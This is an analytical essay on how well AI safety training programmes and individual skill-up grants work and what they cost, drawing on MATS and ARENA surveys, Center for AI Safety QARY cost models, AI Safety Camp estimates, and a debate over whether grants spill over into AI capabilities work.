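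ARENA is the closest of these programmes to pure training. Its course in London lasts about five weeks and teaches the machine-learning skills used in safety research. When its sixth course ended, ARENA reported that four participants had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time technical safety work within four months, while 23 were applying or planning to. These results are hardly comparable with the much higher figures from MATS, because ARENA surveyed participants on the last day and MATS mostly did so a year or more later. Participants in the two 2026 courses rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 for the seventh course and 8.8 for the eighth. Enjoyment is weak evidence about careers, and the eighth course ended only in June.

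A funder shouldn't apply any of these percentages to individual skill-up grants. In the 2024 MATS survey, 72% of respondents said that mentorship provided the most value in the fellowship or a significant portion of it, and 82% said the same of their peers. A person studying alone on a stipend gets neither mentorship nor peers. Programmes also choose from large pools of applicants. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, according to the MATS analysis. People who get through such selection would probably do well with many kinds of support.

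### What would they have done otherwise?

If 80% of participants go on to work in safety, the programme may have had a large effect or almost none. If 60% of participants would have entered the field without it, the programme raised their chances by 20 percentage points, as much as the grant in the invented example. If 75% would have done so, it raised their chances by only five points, and a skill-up grant with that effect would cost four times as much per researcher-year as the one in the example.

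Programmes usually estimate their effect by asking participants. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another question asked about timing, and 10% said the fellowship had brought publication forward by more than six months, while 14% said by one to six months. The 78% figure is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who saw only a one-in-five chance that the publication would not have happened could honestly tick "possibly". The question was also about publications, most commonly posts on the online forum LessWrong, and someone might have had the same career without the publication.

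The written answers are more revealing. One person said that without the programme they would have spent more time improving their coding. A machine-learning engineer thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. The clearest case of a career that the programme created is a third person, who would probably not have gone into technical research at all and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

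In the survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, describes this as possibly the most significant finding in the MATS report. People keen enough to do a fellowship unpaid are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so what looks like the programme's effect on people may reflect its skill at choosing them. That worry is reasonable, but the result is stronger evidence about the stipend than about the fellowship, because these alumni would have come without the $4,800 a month paid in summer 2023. This matters for skill-up grants, which consist almost entirely of a stipend. However, the other 70% would not have come unpaid, and going unpaid is much harder for a year of private study than for a short fellowship with mentors.

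Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, answered that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't need to be the only reason they get hired. He added that its fellows would presumably take a job at a safety organisation if they could get one immediately, since the fellowship pays less and carries less prestige. This is a fair defence of the programme, but it means a funder should count the months gained rather than the careers. In the survey, few alumni reported gaining more than six months, at least for publications.

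Even a complete record of participants' careers would not show whether their employers could have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that comes close to measuring this. 80,000 Hours, which also helps employers find candidates, identified 15 placements in which the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering. This does not show that the next candidate would have been worse, but a funder could easily check the same thing for its grantees' first jobs.

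### Comparing applicants on either side of the bar

Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact, and found that none had published results with a comparison group or followed up with the people it rejected. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, stated that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define the term or explain how it arrived at the figure.

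As a remedy, she proposes a standard method called regression discontinuity. Many programmes score their applicants and accept those above a cut-off. People just above and just below it should be about equally promising, so a difference in what they do later is probably due to the programme. She suggests checking who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Much of that information is public, so the study could use past applicants and would not depend on anyone filling in a form. The programmes would still need consent or another legal basis for using the data.

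The method works best if selectors can't tell borderline applicants apart, and some evidence suggests that they can't. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who revisited first impressions of 60 junior researchers. The average rating of promise had hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had at first been judged "below average".

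Sample size is a bigger obstacle. If 40% of rejected applicants enter the field and a grant raises this to 60%, a simple comparison needs nearly 100 people on each side of the bar to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a ten-point rise takes nearly 400 on each side, and a full regression discontinuity needs even more. BlueDot has made only 84 career transition grants, and many of the recipients were presumably well above the bar. To get a large enough sample, several funders would have to pool their records, as Thomas-Walters recommends for the programmes.

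The method has further difficulties when applied to skill-up grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers knew the cut-off and could add their own scores, so a manager determined to fund an applicant might have pushed them just above it. A two-year master's degree would not be finished after 18 months. Some rejected applicants would also get money elsewhere, which would shrink the measured difference. This isn't really a flaw, because a funder wants to know what its own grant adds when other funders exist.

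Several people who run or study such programmes raised the more basic objection that most of the benefit may come from a few outstanding participants who were well above the bar for acceptance. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, guessed that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help, and that a funder deciding whether to accept ten more people needs results for people near the bar. She seems to be right for a funder deciding on its next grant, but those results would be less helpful for deciding whether the whole programme should exist.

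A lottery among borderline applicants would give cleaner results. Kidd opposes one for MATS because its mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows. He also notes that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait when advanced AI may be only a few years away. The first reason hardly applies to stipends for private study, which involve no mentor. A funder with 40 borderline applications and money for 20 could choose 20 by lottery and check what all 40 applicants were doing 18 months later, without spending more on grants.

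Nobody seems to have done this for skill-up grants. The audit covered programmes rather than funders that pay individuals. Sempere's review had no comparison group, and neither do Coefficient Giving's published results. Kidd believes Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS that it never released, so better evidence may exist in private. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit, and aims to add a comparison group or follow up with rejected applicants for its next cohort.

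## What does it cost to gain one more safety researcher?

The most detailed public estimates of what it costs to train safety researchers come from a set of models that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published in 2023. One part, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, covers four student programmes. It puts the cost of a unit of research at between about $2,900 and about $209,000, depending on the programme. Other organisations have published a cost per new researcher, or only the cost of a place on a programme, so the figures can't be compared directly.

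### The quality-adjusted research year

The centre's unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done now by a machine-learning scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The research is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

Other people's work gets a weight relative to this standard. An hour from a professor counts as ten, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth. The centre gives research on trojans (hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model) a relevance of 10, and research that it thinks has little to do with safety a relevance of zero. The formula for one participant is:

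*scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)*

The modellers calculate this with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit.

Of the four programmes, undergraduate stipends are the closest to a skill-up grant. They went to students who had been matched with a safety research opportunity. The modelled budget is $50,000, including $1,900 of fixed costs. The modellers initially assumed that each student had a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 years of relevant work, or 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. The total was 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each.

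They then replaced the 2% with estimates of how likely the students were to pursue safety seriously, get into a top PhD programme and find a research job, with and without the stipend. That raised the total to 130 QARYs. Adjusting for ability and relevance raised it to 900, almost entirely because of relevance, since the students were of about average ability. Finally, the modellers allowed for low productivity early in a career, people leaving AI, and the lower value of later research, which reduced the total to 17 QARYs, or about $2,900 per QARY.

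For comparison, the centre estimated that paying an excellent scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year would gain 84 QARYs, at about $6,000 each. The total is so high because the centre assumed that this scientist was ten times as able as the average and that the topic was ten times as relevant as the standard. A scientist of average ability would produce about 8.4 QARYs, at $60,000 each. The stipends gained about a fifth as many QARYs as the excellent scientist for $50,000, so gaining 84 through stipends would cost about $250,000, half as much as paying that scientist.

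An average scientist working on trojans at full productivity produces ten QARYs a year, so a cost of $2,900 per QARY is about $29,000 for a year of that scientist's work.

### Which assumptions matter most

The centre treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today. At that rate, research done in eight years, when an undergraduate might be finishing a PhD, is worth 17% as much. The modellers argue that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, so people who start early have more influence, and they think even a 30% annual discount is plausible. They acknowledge that others might prefer later research, because the best safety work may require studying more advanced models.

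The discount rate changes the costs a lot but usually doesn't change how the student programmes rank. The exception is a university student group, which ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones, because some of its members are already PhD students and will produce research sooner. The comparison with the scientist is probably more sensitive to the rate, since the scientist starts work immediately.

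Relevance matters even more: according to the modellers, two plausible views about which research is relevant could change a programme's benefit by a factor of 1,000. By comparison, changing the chances of getting a research job by about a third, or non-labour fixed costs by a factor of three, had a modest effect. Relevance also seems to be the weakest part of the estimate. A 10% chance that a student moves to research with a relevance of 100 counts the same as a 1% chance of moving to research with a relevance of 1,000, and nobody can measure either the probability or the relevance. The modellers say that most of their inputs were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted.

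The published description of the formula doesn't include a term for speeding up AI capabilities. A student who ends up making AI systems more powerful would score zero for relevance, the same as one who studies something harmless. The formula could easily allow negative relevance, but someone would have to decide how negative it should be.

As with the hypothetical skill-up grant, the cost for the students leaves out their later salaries. The $500,000 for the scientist presumably includes a salary, so the comparison understates the students' relative cost.

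If the stipends had only half the assumed effect, because more of the students would have gone into safety research anyway, the gain would fall from 17 QARYs to 8.5 and the cost per QARY would rise to about $5,900. That is almost exactly the cost per QARY of paying the scientist, so the stipends would no longer have an advantage. Halving the effect is a reasonable test because these students had already found a research opportunity, and some would probably have taken it without the money.

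The centre used the same unit for events aimed at working researchers, and some of those results are hard to believe. It estimated that a $5,200 social at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gained 150 QARYs, at about $35 each. The modellers assumed that the event would slightly shift the interests of roughly 300 people for years afterwards, and they based attendance on a rough guess at how many people stayed for more than five minutes. A reader who checked the code calculated that this was about half a QARY per person and found it surprising. Assuming a tiny effect on many long careers can produce almost any cost per QARY, and no survey could reliably detect an effect that small.

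### AI Safety Camp's cost per new researcher

AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to assess its results. During its ninth edition, the camp reported a preliminary finding that it creates one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. Arb presumably divided the camp's funding by the number of alumni it counted as new researchers. A former participant who defended the estimate said Arb mostly asked alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now.

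The weakest assumption is that none of these researchers would have entered the field without the camp. If half of those whom Arb credited to the camp would have done so anyway, each additional researcher cost $24,000 to $60,000. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, said she was unsure how well the camp's most successful alumni would have done without it. She had asked Arb to interview them about this for a second report.

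Arb was also not independent of the camp. Critics pointed out that the camp had paid for the assessment. *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a later fundraising appeal by another organiser, Remmelt Ellen, lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp and counts two camp alumni among Arb's founders. Arb's figure could still be right, but a funder should want a second estimate from someone else.

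One critic objected to counting researchers at all, because a few people produce most of the valuable research. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, felt good about the fund's grants to the early camps. But he thought the people leading projects had become markedly weaker, so he did not want to judge the next camp by the average of past ones. Any published cost per researcher is based on past participants, while a donor is paying for the next group, who may be worse or have more alternatives.

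A simple count can also include people whose jobs the organisers think do more harm than good. Ellen's list of alumni jobs includes one at OpenAI, and he adds that the organisers consider positions there "net negative" and are seriously concerned about those at other companies building advanced AI. Arb's count may include that person as a success.

The price is also low because the organisers accept very little pay. They ran the ninth edition, which had 130 participants on 26 projects, "without funds" and said that their savings were running out. For the eleventh, Ellen planned to pay himself and a colleague $30,500 each. If "funding" means only donations, the estimate leaves out much of the organisers' work, and another group running the same camp at ordinary salaries would pay more.

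Ellen's budget for that edition shows how much stipends add to the cost. The camp could run 35 projects without stipends for $70,000. For $300,000, it could run 40 projects and pay $1,500 to each project leader and $1,000 to each other participant who said the money would help. The larger budget comes to about $2,000 a person for three months, but the extra $230,000 pays for only five more projects. If these had five people each, as in the ninth edition, and the stipends had no other benefit, each additional participant would cost about $9,000.

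The organisers expect stipends to do more than that. They say the money helps people commit to a project and saves young researchers from taking side jobs. Chris Leong, who led a project, said his stipend made him less stressed about money and let him concentrate on the work. He also credited the weekly meetings, which cost very little, with getting him to do work he would otherwise have put off until the next day.

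### What a place costs now

More recent figures mostly give the cost of a training place, which is only one input to the cost per researcher. MATS offers fellows in its winter 2027 cohort $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, or about $18,000. Fellows on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, or about $44,000 over the program. A technical fellow could therefore use about $62,000, not counting housing, meals, travel or MATS's own staff.

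Computing accounts for most of the recent increase. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and, for the same period, $12,000 for computing, or a little over $4,000 a month. MATS says the computing budget in autumn was $8,000 a month. The maximum computing budget has roughly doubled twice within a year, while the stipend has risen by less than a third. A self-taught researcher with a few hundred dollars for computing may be able to repeat published work, but would struggle to run the larger experiments that a fellow can now afford.

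ARENA's five-week course probably costs much less per person. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant to ARENA of £817,200, or about $1 million. If the grant paid for three courses of 27 people, the size of the sixth course, each place would cost about $12,000. If it paid for two, each place would cost about $18,500. The number of courses is a guess, and other donors may also have contributed.

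BlueDot Impact's career transition grants average about $63,000, close to the maximum stipend and computing budget for a technical MATS fellow. The real cost may be a little lower, because recipients are asked to return unspent money if they find a full-time job before the grant ends. The cost per additional researcher depends on how much a grant raises the recipient's chance of a safety career. If it raises the chance by 20 percentage points, each additional career costs about $315,000. If it raises the chance by 10 points, each costs about $630,000. Both estimates are far above the figure for AI Safety Camp, though these estimates include some people moving into biosecurity.

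### Why the figures are hard to compare

The last four rows of the table give the cost of a place or a grant, without an estimate of how many researchers it adds.

| Source and programme | Price | What counts as a researcher | What counts as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, undergraduate stipends | $2,900 per QARY | An average scientist's year, adjusted for topic and timing | The programme's budget |
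| Center for AI Safety, university student group | $7,000 per QARY | As above | The programme's budget |
| Center for AI Safety, summer course in machine-learning safety | $52,000 per QARY | As above | The programme's budget |
| Center for AI Safety, Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $209,000 per QARY | As above | The programme's budget |
| Center for AI Safety, excellent scientist for a year | $6,000 per QARY | As above | A year of funding |
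| Arb Research, for AI Safety Camp | $12,000–30,000 per researcher | A new researcher credited to the camp | Funding, probably without unpaid work |
| Ellen, eleventh camp with stipends | About $2,000 per person | Not estimated | Organisers' low pay and stipends |
| MATS, technical track, winter 2027 | Up to $62,000 per place | Not estimated | Stipend and computing only |
| ARENA, if the 2025 grant paid for two or three courses | $12,000–18,500 per place | Not estimated | One funder's grant |
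| BlueDot Impact, career transition grant | $63,000 per grant | Not estimated | The award, without staff time |

If a new researcher works in the field for five years, AI Safety Camp's cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher comes to $2,400 to $6,000 per year of work. That range includes the $2,900 per QARY for undergraduate stipends only by coincidence, because a year of work can be worth more or less than one QARY. An average engineer working on trojans at full productivity produces one QARY a year, an average scientist on the same topic produces ten, and work done several years from now counts for much less than either. Arb's result doesn't show which kind of researcher the camp produced.

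Even within the centre's models, the differences between programmes should not be used to judge the programmes overall. The Atlas Fellowship had broader aims than technical safety research, and its main organisers were too busy to check the modellers' assumptions. Its cost is high partly because it spent $9 million on what seems to have been little more than 100 teenagers, who would not do research for many years, if at all. The summer course did badly mainly because the modellers thought it would barely change what its students later worked on. A QARY measures only technical research, so none of the four programmes gets credit for people who go into policy.

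### How a grant differs from a place on a programme

A place on a programme includes supervision that an individual grant usually does not. MATS fellows, for example, check in regularly with both a mentor and a research manager. Funding someone without this supervision costs less, but they will probably gain less, so the cost of a programme place cannot be used to estimate the cost of an individual grant.

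Mentoring can take up valuable research time even when mentors are unpaid. Suppose the excellent scientist in the centre's model spends two hours a week for 12 weeks supervising a student. Those 24 hours are 1.2% of a working year, so at 84 QARYs a year the scientist gives up about one QARY of their own research. The 24 or so students with stipends gained an average of only 0.7 QARYs each, so on these assumptions supervising one of them would reduce the total amount of research. A supervisor of average ability would give up only about a tenth of a QARY, and a good student might also save the supervisor some work. But a funder that ignores mentors' time will overrate programmes that use the best mentors.

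AI Safety Camp relies less on well-known mentors than MATS does. Linsefors says that MATS has to make the most of a small pool of them, whereas the camp lets less established researchers propose projects and gives them extra people to work with. The camp can therefore take many more participants, including some whom more selective programmes reject. However, the project leader and the team may all know too little to choose a good project. The organisers try to reduce this risk by requiring a written plan, helping to improve it, and making leaders take an active part in the work.

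Selecting applicants also costs money, but this cost often goes unrecorded. BlueDot may review an applicant's work, ask an outside expert, contact a reference and hold an interview before it makes a grant. The $63,000 average covers only the award, not the staff who do this work and advise recipients afterwards. A programme's full budget would normally include its selection staff, so comparing the two figures makes an individual grant look cheaper than it is. In the centre's models, fixed costs range from about 1% of the budget for the summer course to 19% for the student group, so overhead alone cannot explain why some programmes cost 70 times as much per QARY as others.

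A funder could also buy supervision for its grantees. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, two hours a week for 12 weeks would add $2,400 to a $63,000 grant, or about 4%. If supervision raised the grant's effect from 20 percentage points to 21, the cost per additional researcher would stay about the same. This assumes the funder could find a competent supervisor with enough time.

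## Why might skill-up grants help capabilities more than grants to people who could already be hired?

The researcher-year calculation counts a trainee who ends up in capabilities work as zero, but a funder who thinks such work does harm should count that outcome as negative. The funder may need to subtract more for skill-up grants than for other grants, because training can give someone the ability to do capabilities work, whereas someone who could already be hired has that ability without the grant.

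### The exchange between Chan and Zhang

Two managers of the Long-Term Future Fund discussed this problem publicly in 2023, when the fund was short of money. One of them, Linchuan Zhang (Linch 2023), had asked donors for about $2.7 million to cover the fund's next six months. A potential donor replied that they would have given $300,000 to $400,000 but worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. Zhang answered that he couldn't promise a donation would do more good than harm. He thought the most obvious way the fund's projects could backfire was by advancing capabilities more than safety, and noted that some grantees go on to work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

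Lawrence Chan argued that a lack of grants could push people towards these companies. Chan worked at ARC Evals, on safety standards for AI companies, and had handled more of the fund's recent AI safety applications than any other manager. He guessed that the fund's shortage of money was sending more researchers to Anthropic, since there were few other ways to work on safety. He knew people who were interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because those were the only jobs they could find that were close to safety and offered a little stability. He strongly suspected that many of the people he wanted to fund but couldn't would be much less likely to join such a company if they got a grant.

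Zhang agreed, but only while the fund had so little money. If donations let it lower its funding bar to roughly its early 2023 level, he would still want to make skill-up grants to fairly promising people, and he still thought these grants quite cost-effective. However, he expected them to cause more capabilities spillover than grants to people who could get a job at a company like Anthropic but choose not to. He was fairly confident that skill-up grants were more likely to cause spillover, but less sure that the expected amount was larger, because that also depends on how much each person would contribute to capabilities.

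Both managers could be right, because they were mostly talking about different applicants. In Zhang's appeal, Oliver Habryka, another manager, said that part of the backlog came from MATS participants who wanted to continue the research they had started there. These people had a project and some training, and many presumably had other job prospects, so they could well join a company if refused a grant. A lower bar would admit less experienced people, who couldn't get a research job at Anthropic that year with or without a grant. Zhang did see one possible substantive disagreement, which was that Chan, and perhaps Habryka, might prefer to fund moderately good direct work ahead of almost all skill-up grants.

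The shortage eased within weeks. By 13 September, Zhang counted about $3.3 million in additional money, including matching funds, and no longer thought the fund would be very short over the next six months. But a good researcher can also go unfunded when money is plentiful. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice from Coefficient Giving, most of the available capital can't be granted until a tiny number of people find and vet opportunities. An applicant who hears nothing for months because nobody has time to read the application may take a company job as readily as one who is rejected.

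Chan's reasoning also resembles the fund's later case for its own survival. *A qualitative case for LTFF* lists paying early-stage technical safety researchers outside the major AI companies among the things that almost no other funder did. It estimates that ten person-years, split between career transitions and independent research, would cost about $1 million, so keeping one person out of a company for a year might cost around $100,000.

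### What the argument assumes

Zhang gave his expectation about skill-up grants in one sentence, without spelling out his reasons. A plausible version of the argument has four premises:

- Training creates a skill that safety organisations and capabilities teams both want.
- A newcomer's commitment to safety is less tested than that of someone already established.
- Turning down an available job at a frontier company is evidence of commitment.
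- There may be too few safety posts for everyone who trains, while companies want people with the same skills.

If all four premises are true, skill-up grants produce more people who can do capabilities work, and some of them will have weaker reasons to refuse it and no safety job to take instead. Each premise is plausible but weaker than it first looks.

### Would trainees have learned the same skills in industry?

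A grant doesn't add to the supply of capabilities researchers if the recipient would have learned machine learning at a company anyway. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, makes this argument about MATS. Its median participant was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. He believed that most would have ended up working in AI regardless.

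That is convincing for the machine-learning students but less so for the physicists, who have other careers open to them. A skill-up grant can also go to someone much further from AI than a typical MATS participant, such as a philosopher or a civil engineer who might never learn to train a model without it. Someone who would have learned eventually may learn several months sooner with a grant, and a capabilities team that later hires them gains those months.

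Some training is of little use for capabilities work. A lawyer who spends six months studying AI governance is hardly more valuable to a team that trains models. The premise applies mainly to people who learn machine-learning engineering or empirical research, the skills many technical trainees want.

Research by people who could already be hired can also speed up capabilities through its results, even if they never change jobs. Zhang expected this to be a bigger problem for research on making current kinds of AI system safe than for other safety research. He and Chan both pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, as the most likely past example. A beginner who spends a few months repeating published experiments is unlikely to discover anything comparable. A grant to someone who could already be hired could therefore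 speed up capabilities more than a skill-up grant, even if the beginner is more likely to end up on a capabilities team.

### How much does turning down a job prove?

Newcomers may sincerely care about safety and later change their minds, and most have given up less for it than someone who has turned down a well-paid job. A programme can test commitment in other ways. Kidd says that MATS paid significantly less than its median participant could earn in an industry internship, asked applicants to engage with complex safety questions, and expected them to know the material from an introductory course.

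Lower pay is a useful filter for commitment among people who could get the internship. But the same grants were substantially higher than comparable academic salaries, so for a student with no industry offer, the stipend may have been the best-paid option available. Accepting it would then be weak evidence of commitment. The filter therefore works less well on people who are not yet close to being hireable, and these are the people a skill-up funder most needs to screen.

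Refusing a job offer is better evidence that a researcher is committed to staying out of capabilities work, though how much better depends on why people refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all hiring-ready researchers are committed in this way, and that 80% of them would turn down an offer from a frontier company, compared with 20% of the others. Then 80% of those who refuse are committed. But some people refuse because they don't want to move or prefer to choose their own projects. If that raises the refusal rate among uncommitted researchers from 20% to 60%, only 57% of those who refuse are committed, barely more than the 50% among all hiring-ready researchers.

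Many hiring-ready applicants have also never received a job offer. Chan had turned down an offer from Anthropic the previous December and mentioned this in his reply as possibly helpful information. An applicant who could probably get such an offer but never applied has given much weaker evidence than Chan did.

Researchers who turn down a company job can still take one later. When the grant runs out, a hiring-ready researcher can apply to a capabilities team immediately, whereas a beginner halfway through a course cannot. The people Chan knew presumably cared about safety, since they wanted work close to it, but they were still interviewing for capabilities teams. The jobs open to researchers when their grants end may therefore matter as much as their initial commitment to safety.

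### Where do people go if there are too few safety jobs?

Some evidence suggests that jobs are scarce. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find better options. Some already had experience in AI safety research. A newly trained person would have to compete with them.

Some jobs don't exist because nobody has founded the organisation that would offer them. lukeprog (2025) argues in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most activities that would make the arrival of very powerful AI go better have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Training more junior researchers does little about this unless some of them start organisations. Kidd reports that by May 2023 three MATS alumni had started organisations,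 or teams within existing ones, that were hiring.

The shortage of safety jobs also affects hiring-ready people, which is what worried Chan. It probably affects newcomers more, because they are less likely to get a job, but hiring-ready people can move to a company faster. So the shortage supports Zhang's claim only to the extent that newcomers become employable by a capabilities team before they can compete for a safety job. That seems quite possible for a good programmer with no research experience.

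A trainee who fails to get a safety job won't necessarily join a frontier company. Zhang was fairly strongly against taking non-safety jobs at the big AI companies. He thought they offered little more career value than an ordinary machine-learning job, such as working on advertising at Google or collision detection at Tesla. If most unsuccessful trainees took ordinary jobs like these, the funder would lose its investment but do little to speed up capabilities. Kidd counts alumni who return to industry as successes if they gain skills that later help them get hired into alignment. Some may well do so, but others may never come back, and a funder can't tell at the time which will.

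Funders could also make independent work more secure. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* proposed insuring people who try to start field-building projects. The funder would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years to anyone it had encouraged who then failed and could not find another decent job. That would cost at most $300,000 a person, and the commenter expected most people to find work within a few months. A similar promise to researchers between grants would give them some of the security that Chan's acquaintances wanted, though it might also attract people who mainly want the income.

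### Likelihood and expected effect

Suppose that a skill-up grant raises a trainee's chance of doing capabilities work by 5 percentage points, and that the trainee would have average productivity, set at 1. The expected spillover into capabilities is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Suppose also that a grant to a researcher who could already be hired raises that chance by only 2 points, perhaps because the finished project impresses a company, but that this researcher would be three times as productive. The expected spillover is then 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. The skill-up grant has a slightly smaller expected spillover, even though it raises the chance of capabilities work by two and a half times as much.

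This is probably why Zhang was more confident about the likelihood than about the expected effect. Frontier companies would hire some of these people today, so they could presumably contribute sooner and more than an average trainee. In the invented example, the hiring-ready researcher has to be more than 2.5 times as productive as the trainee for their grant to have the larger expected effect on capabilities.

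Two more points support Zhang's stronger claim. First, some trainees improve a great deal. If one in ten reached a productivity of 6 and the rest stayed at 1, the average would be 1.5, and the expected spillover from a skill-up grant would rise from 0.05 to 0.075. Second, skill-up grants are often smaller, so a budget funds more of them. At the earlier invented prices of $50,000 for the training and $80,000 for the experienced researcher's project, $1 million funds either 20 skill-up grants with a total expected spillover of 1.0 (0.05 each) or 12.5 projects with a total of 0.75 (0.06 each).

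### When would a grant do more harm than good?

The value formula needs a second term for capabilities work:

*net gain = (rise in the chance of a safety career × years × quality) − h × (rise in the chance of capabilities work × years × productivity)*

Here *h* is the harm done by a standard year of capabilities work divided by the good done by a standard year of safety work. If *h* is 1, a year of capabilities work cancels out a year of safety work.

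The hypothetical $50,000 grant, which raises the chance of a five-year safety career by 20 percentage points, adds an expected 1.0 researcher-year of safety work. Suppose it also raises the chance of a five-year capabilities career by 5 points, with work of the same standard. The second term is then *h* × 0.05 × 5 × 1, or 0.25*h*, and the net gain is 1.0 − 0.25*h*. The grant does net harm only if *h* is above 4, that is, if a year of capabilities work does more than four times as much harm as a year of safety work does good.

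Kidd guessed in 2023 that one more median MATS participant in safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, which puts *h* between 0.1 and 0.2 and would reduce the grant's gain by at most 5%. Someone who believes that capabilities research is bringing a catastrophe closer could choose a far higher value. The break-even point itself also depends on the other inputs:

| Change to the invented example | Value of *h* above which the grant does net harm |
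|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The chance of a safety career rises by 10 points instead of 20 | 2 |
| The chance of capabilities work rises by 10 points instead of 5 | 2 |
| Capabilities careers last ten years and safety careers five | 2 |
| A quarter of the added safety careers are at frontier companies, and the funder counts those as capabilities work | 1.5 |

The last row shows how much the break-even value depends on what counts as safety work. Zhang thought safety jobs at the big companies were good or even great, but held this view only weakly to moderately and accepted that reasonable people disagree. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* judged capacity building largely by whether it sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI. By that standard, even a safety job at a frontier company might count against a grant. If 5 of the 20 points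 move from safety work to capabilities work, safety work rises by 15 points and capabilities work by 10, so the break-even value drops from 4 to 1.5.

Another commenter suggested that capabilities researchers who have learned about safety might be more willing than other capabilities researchers to switch to safety work when new evidence appears, which would lower *h*. Or they might use what they learned to build more capable systems, which would raise it. The commenter thought the overall effect was probably good.

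A grant can also be a poor choice when *h* is still far too low for it to do net harm. The experienced researcher's project cost about $76,000 per researcher-year. If that project has no spillover of its own, the skill-up grant is more expensive once *h* passes about 1.4.

### When the spillover is negative

A grant can reduce the chance of capabilities work, and the second term then adds to its value. This is Chan's claim in the language of the formula. It can be true of skill-up grants too, depending on what the person would otherwise have done. Both of the people in this invented example become 20 points more likely to work in safety:

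| Career | Physicist, without grant | Physicist, with grant | Machine-learning engineer, without grant | Machine-learning engineer, with grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Capabilities | 10% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Something else | 50% | 25% | 30% | 20% |

The physicist probably wouldn't have worked in AI at all, so training makes both safety and capabilities work more likely. The engineer could already have joined a capabilities team, and the grant draws them away from it. Over five years, the net gain in researcher-years is 1.0 − 0.25*h* for the physicist and 1.0 + 0.5*h* for the engineer. If *h* is 1, the gains are 0.75 and 1.5, though the two grants cost the same.

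Funding the engineers reduces the number of people doing capabilities work, but a funder could easily conclude that they are the riskier group. If it made many grants of both kinds and later checked where everyone worked, it would find 20% of the engineers in capabilities and only 15% of the physicists.

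## How large is the spillover, and could it cancel the benefit?

Safety grants can advance AI capabilities in three ways. Recipients can take capabilities jobs, their safety research can help build more powerful models, and safety staff can make a frontier company more attractive to recruits or more respectable to the public. Only the first is specific to training grants, because it depends on skills that the grant paid for. A grant to an established researcher can just as easily cause the other two.

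The spillover is probably too small to cancel the benefit of most grants. MATS, the programme with the best data, seems to have about eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job, and one more person working on capabilities adds little to a large industry. But there are no good figures for individual grants, and a few people may matter far more than all the rest.

### How many trainees take capabilities jobs?

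In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, one respondent out of 72 (1.4%) worked on capabilities, compared with 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or control. MATS later described three alumni who had chosen "capabilities" in the survey, including two who replied too late to be counted in the statistics. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the stage where a model learns from a huge body of text. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and the third worked with start-ups that were meant to improve safety. If nobody else replied late, counting all three would raise the share to about 4%.

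About 85 alumni did not answer, and someone who had left for capabilities work had little reason to fill in a safety programme's survey. The true share of alumni doing capabilities work would be about 6% if one in ten non-respondents did it, and between 11% and 12% if one in five did.

A newer figure is less favourable. In a 2026 comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone at MATS, apparently Kidd, wrote that its long-run career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The 2024 survey implies a ratio of 35 to one, excluding independent researchers. The commenter didn't explain whom the data cover or how MATS classified the roles. Later cohorts may have made different choices, or some alumni may have moved to capabilities after a few years in safety. The newer data may also include alumni who didn't answer the survey.

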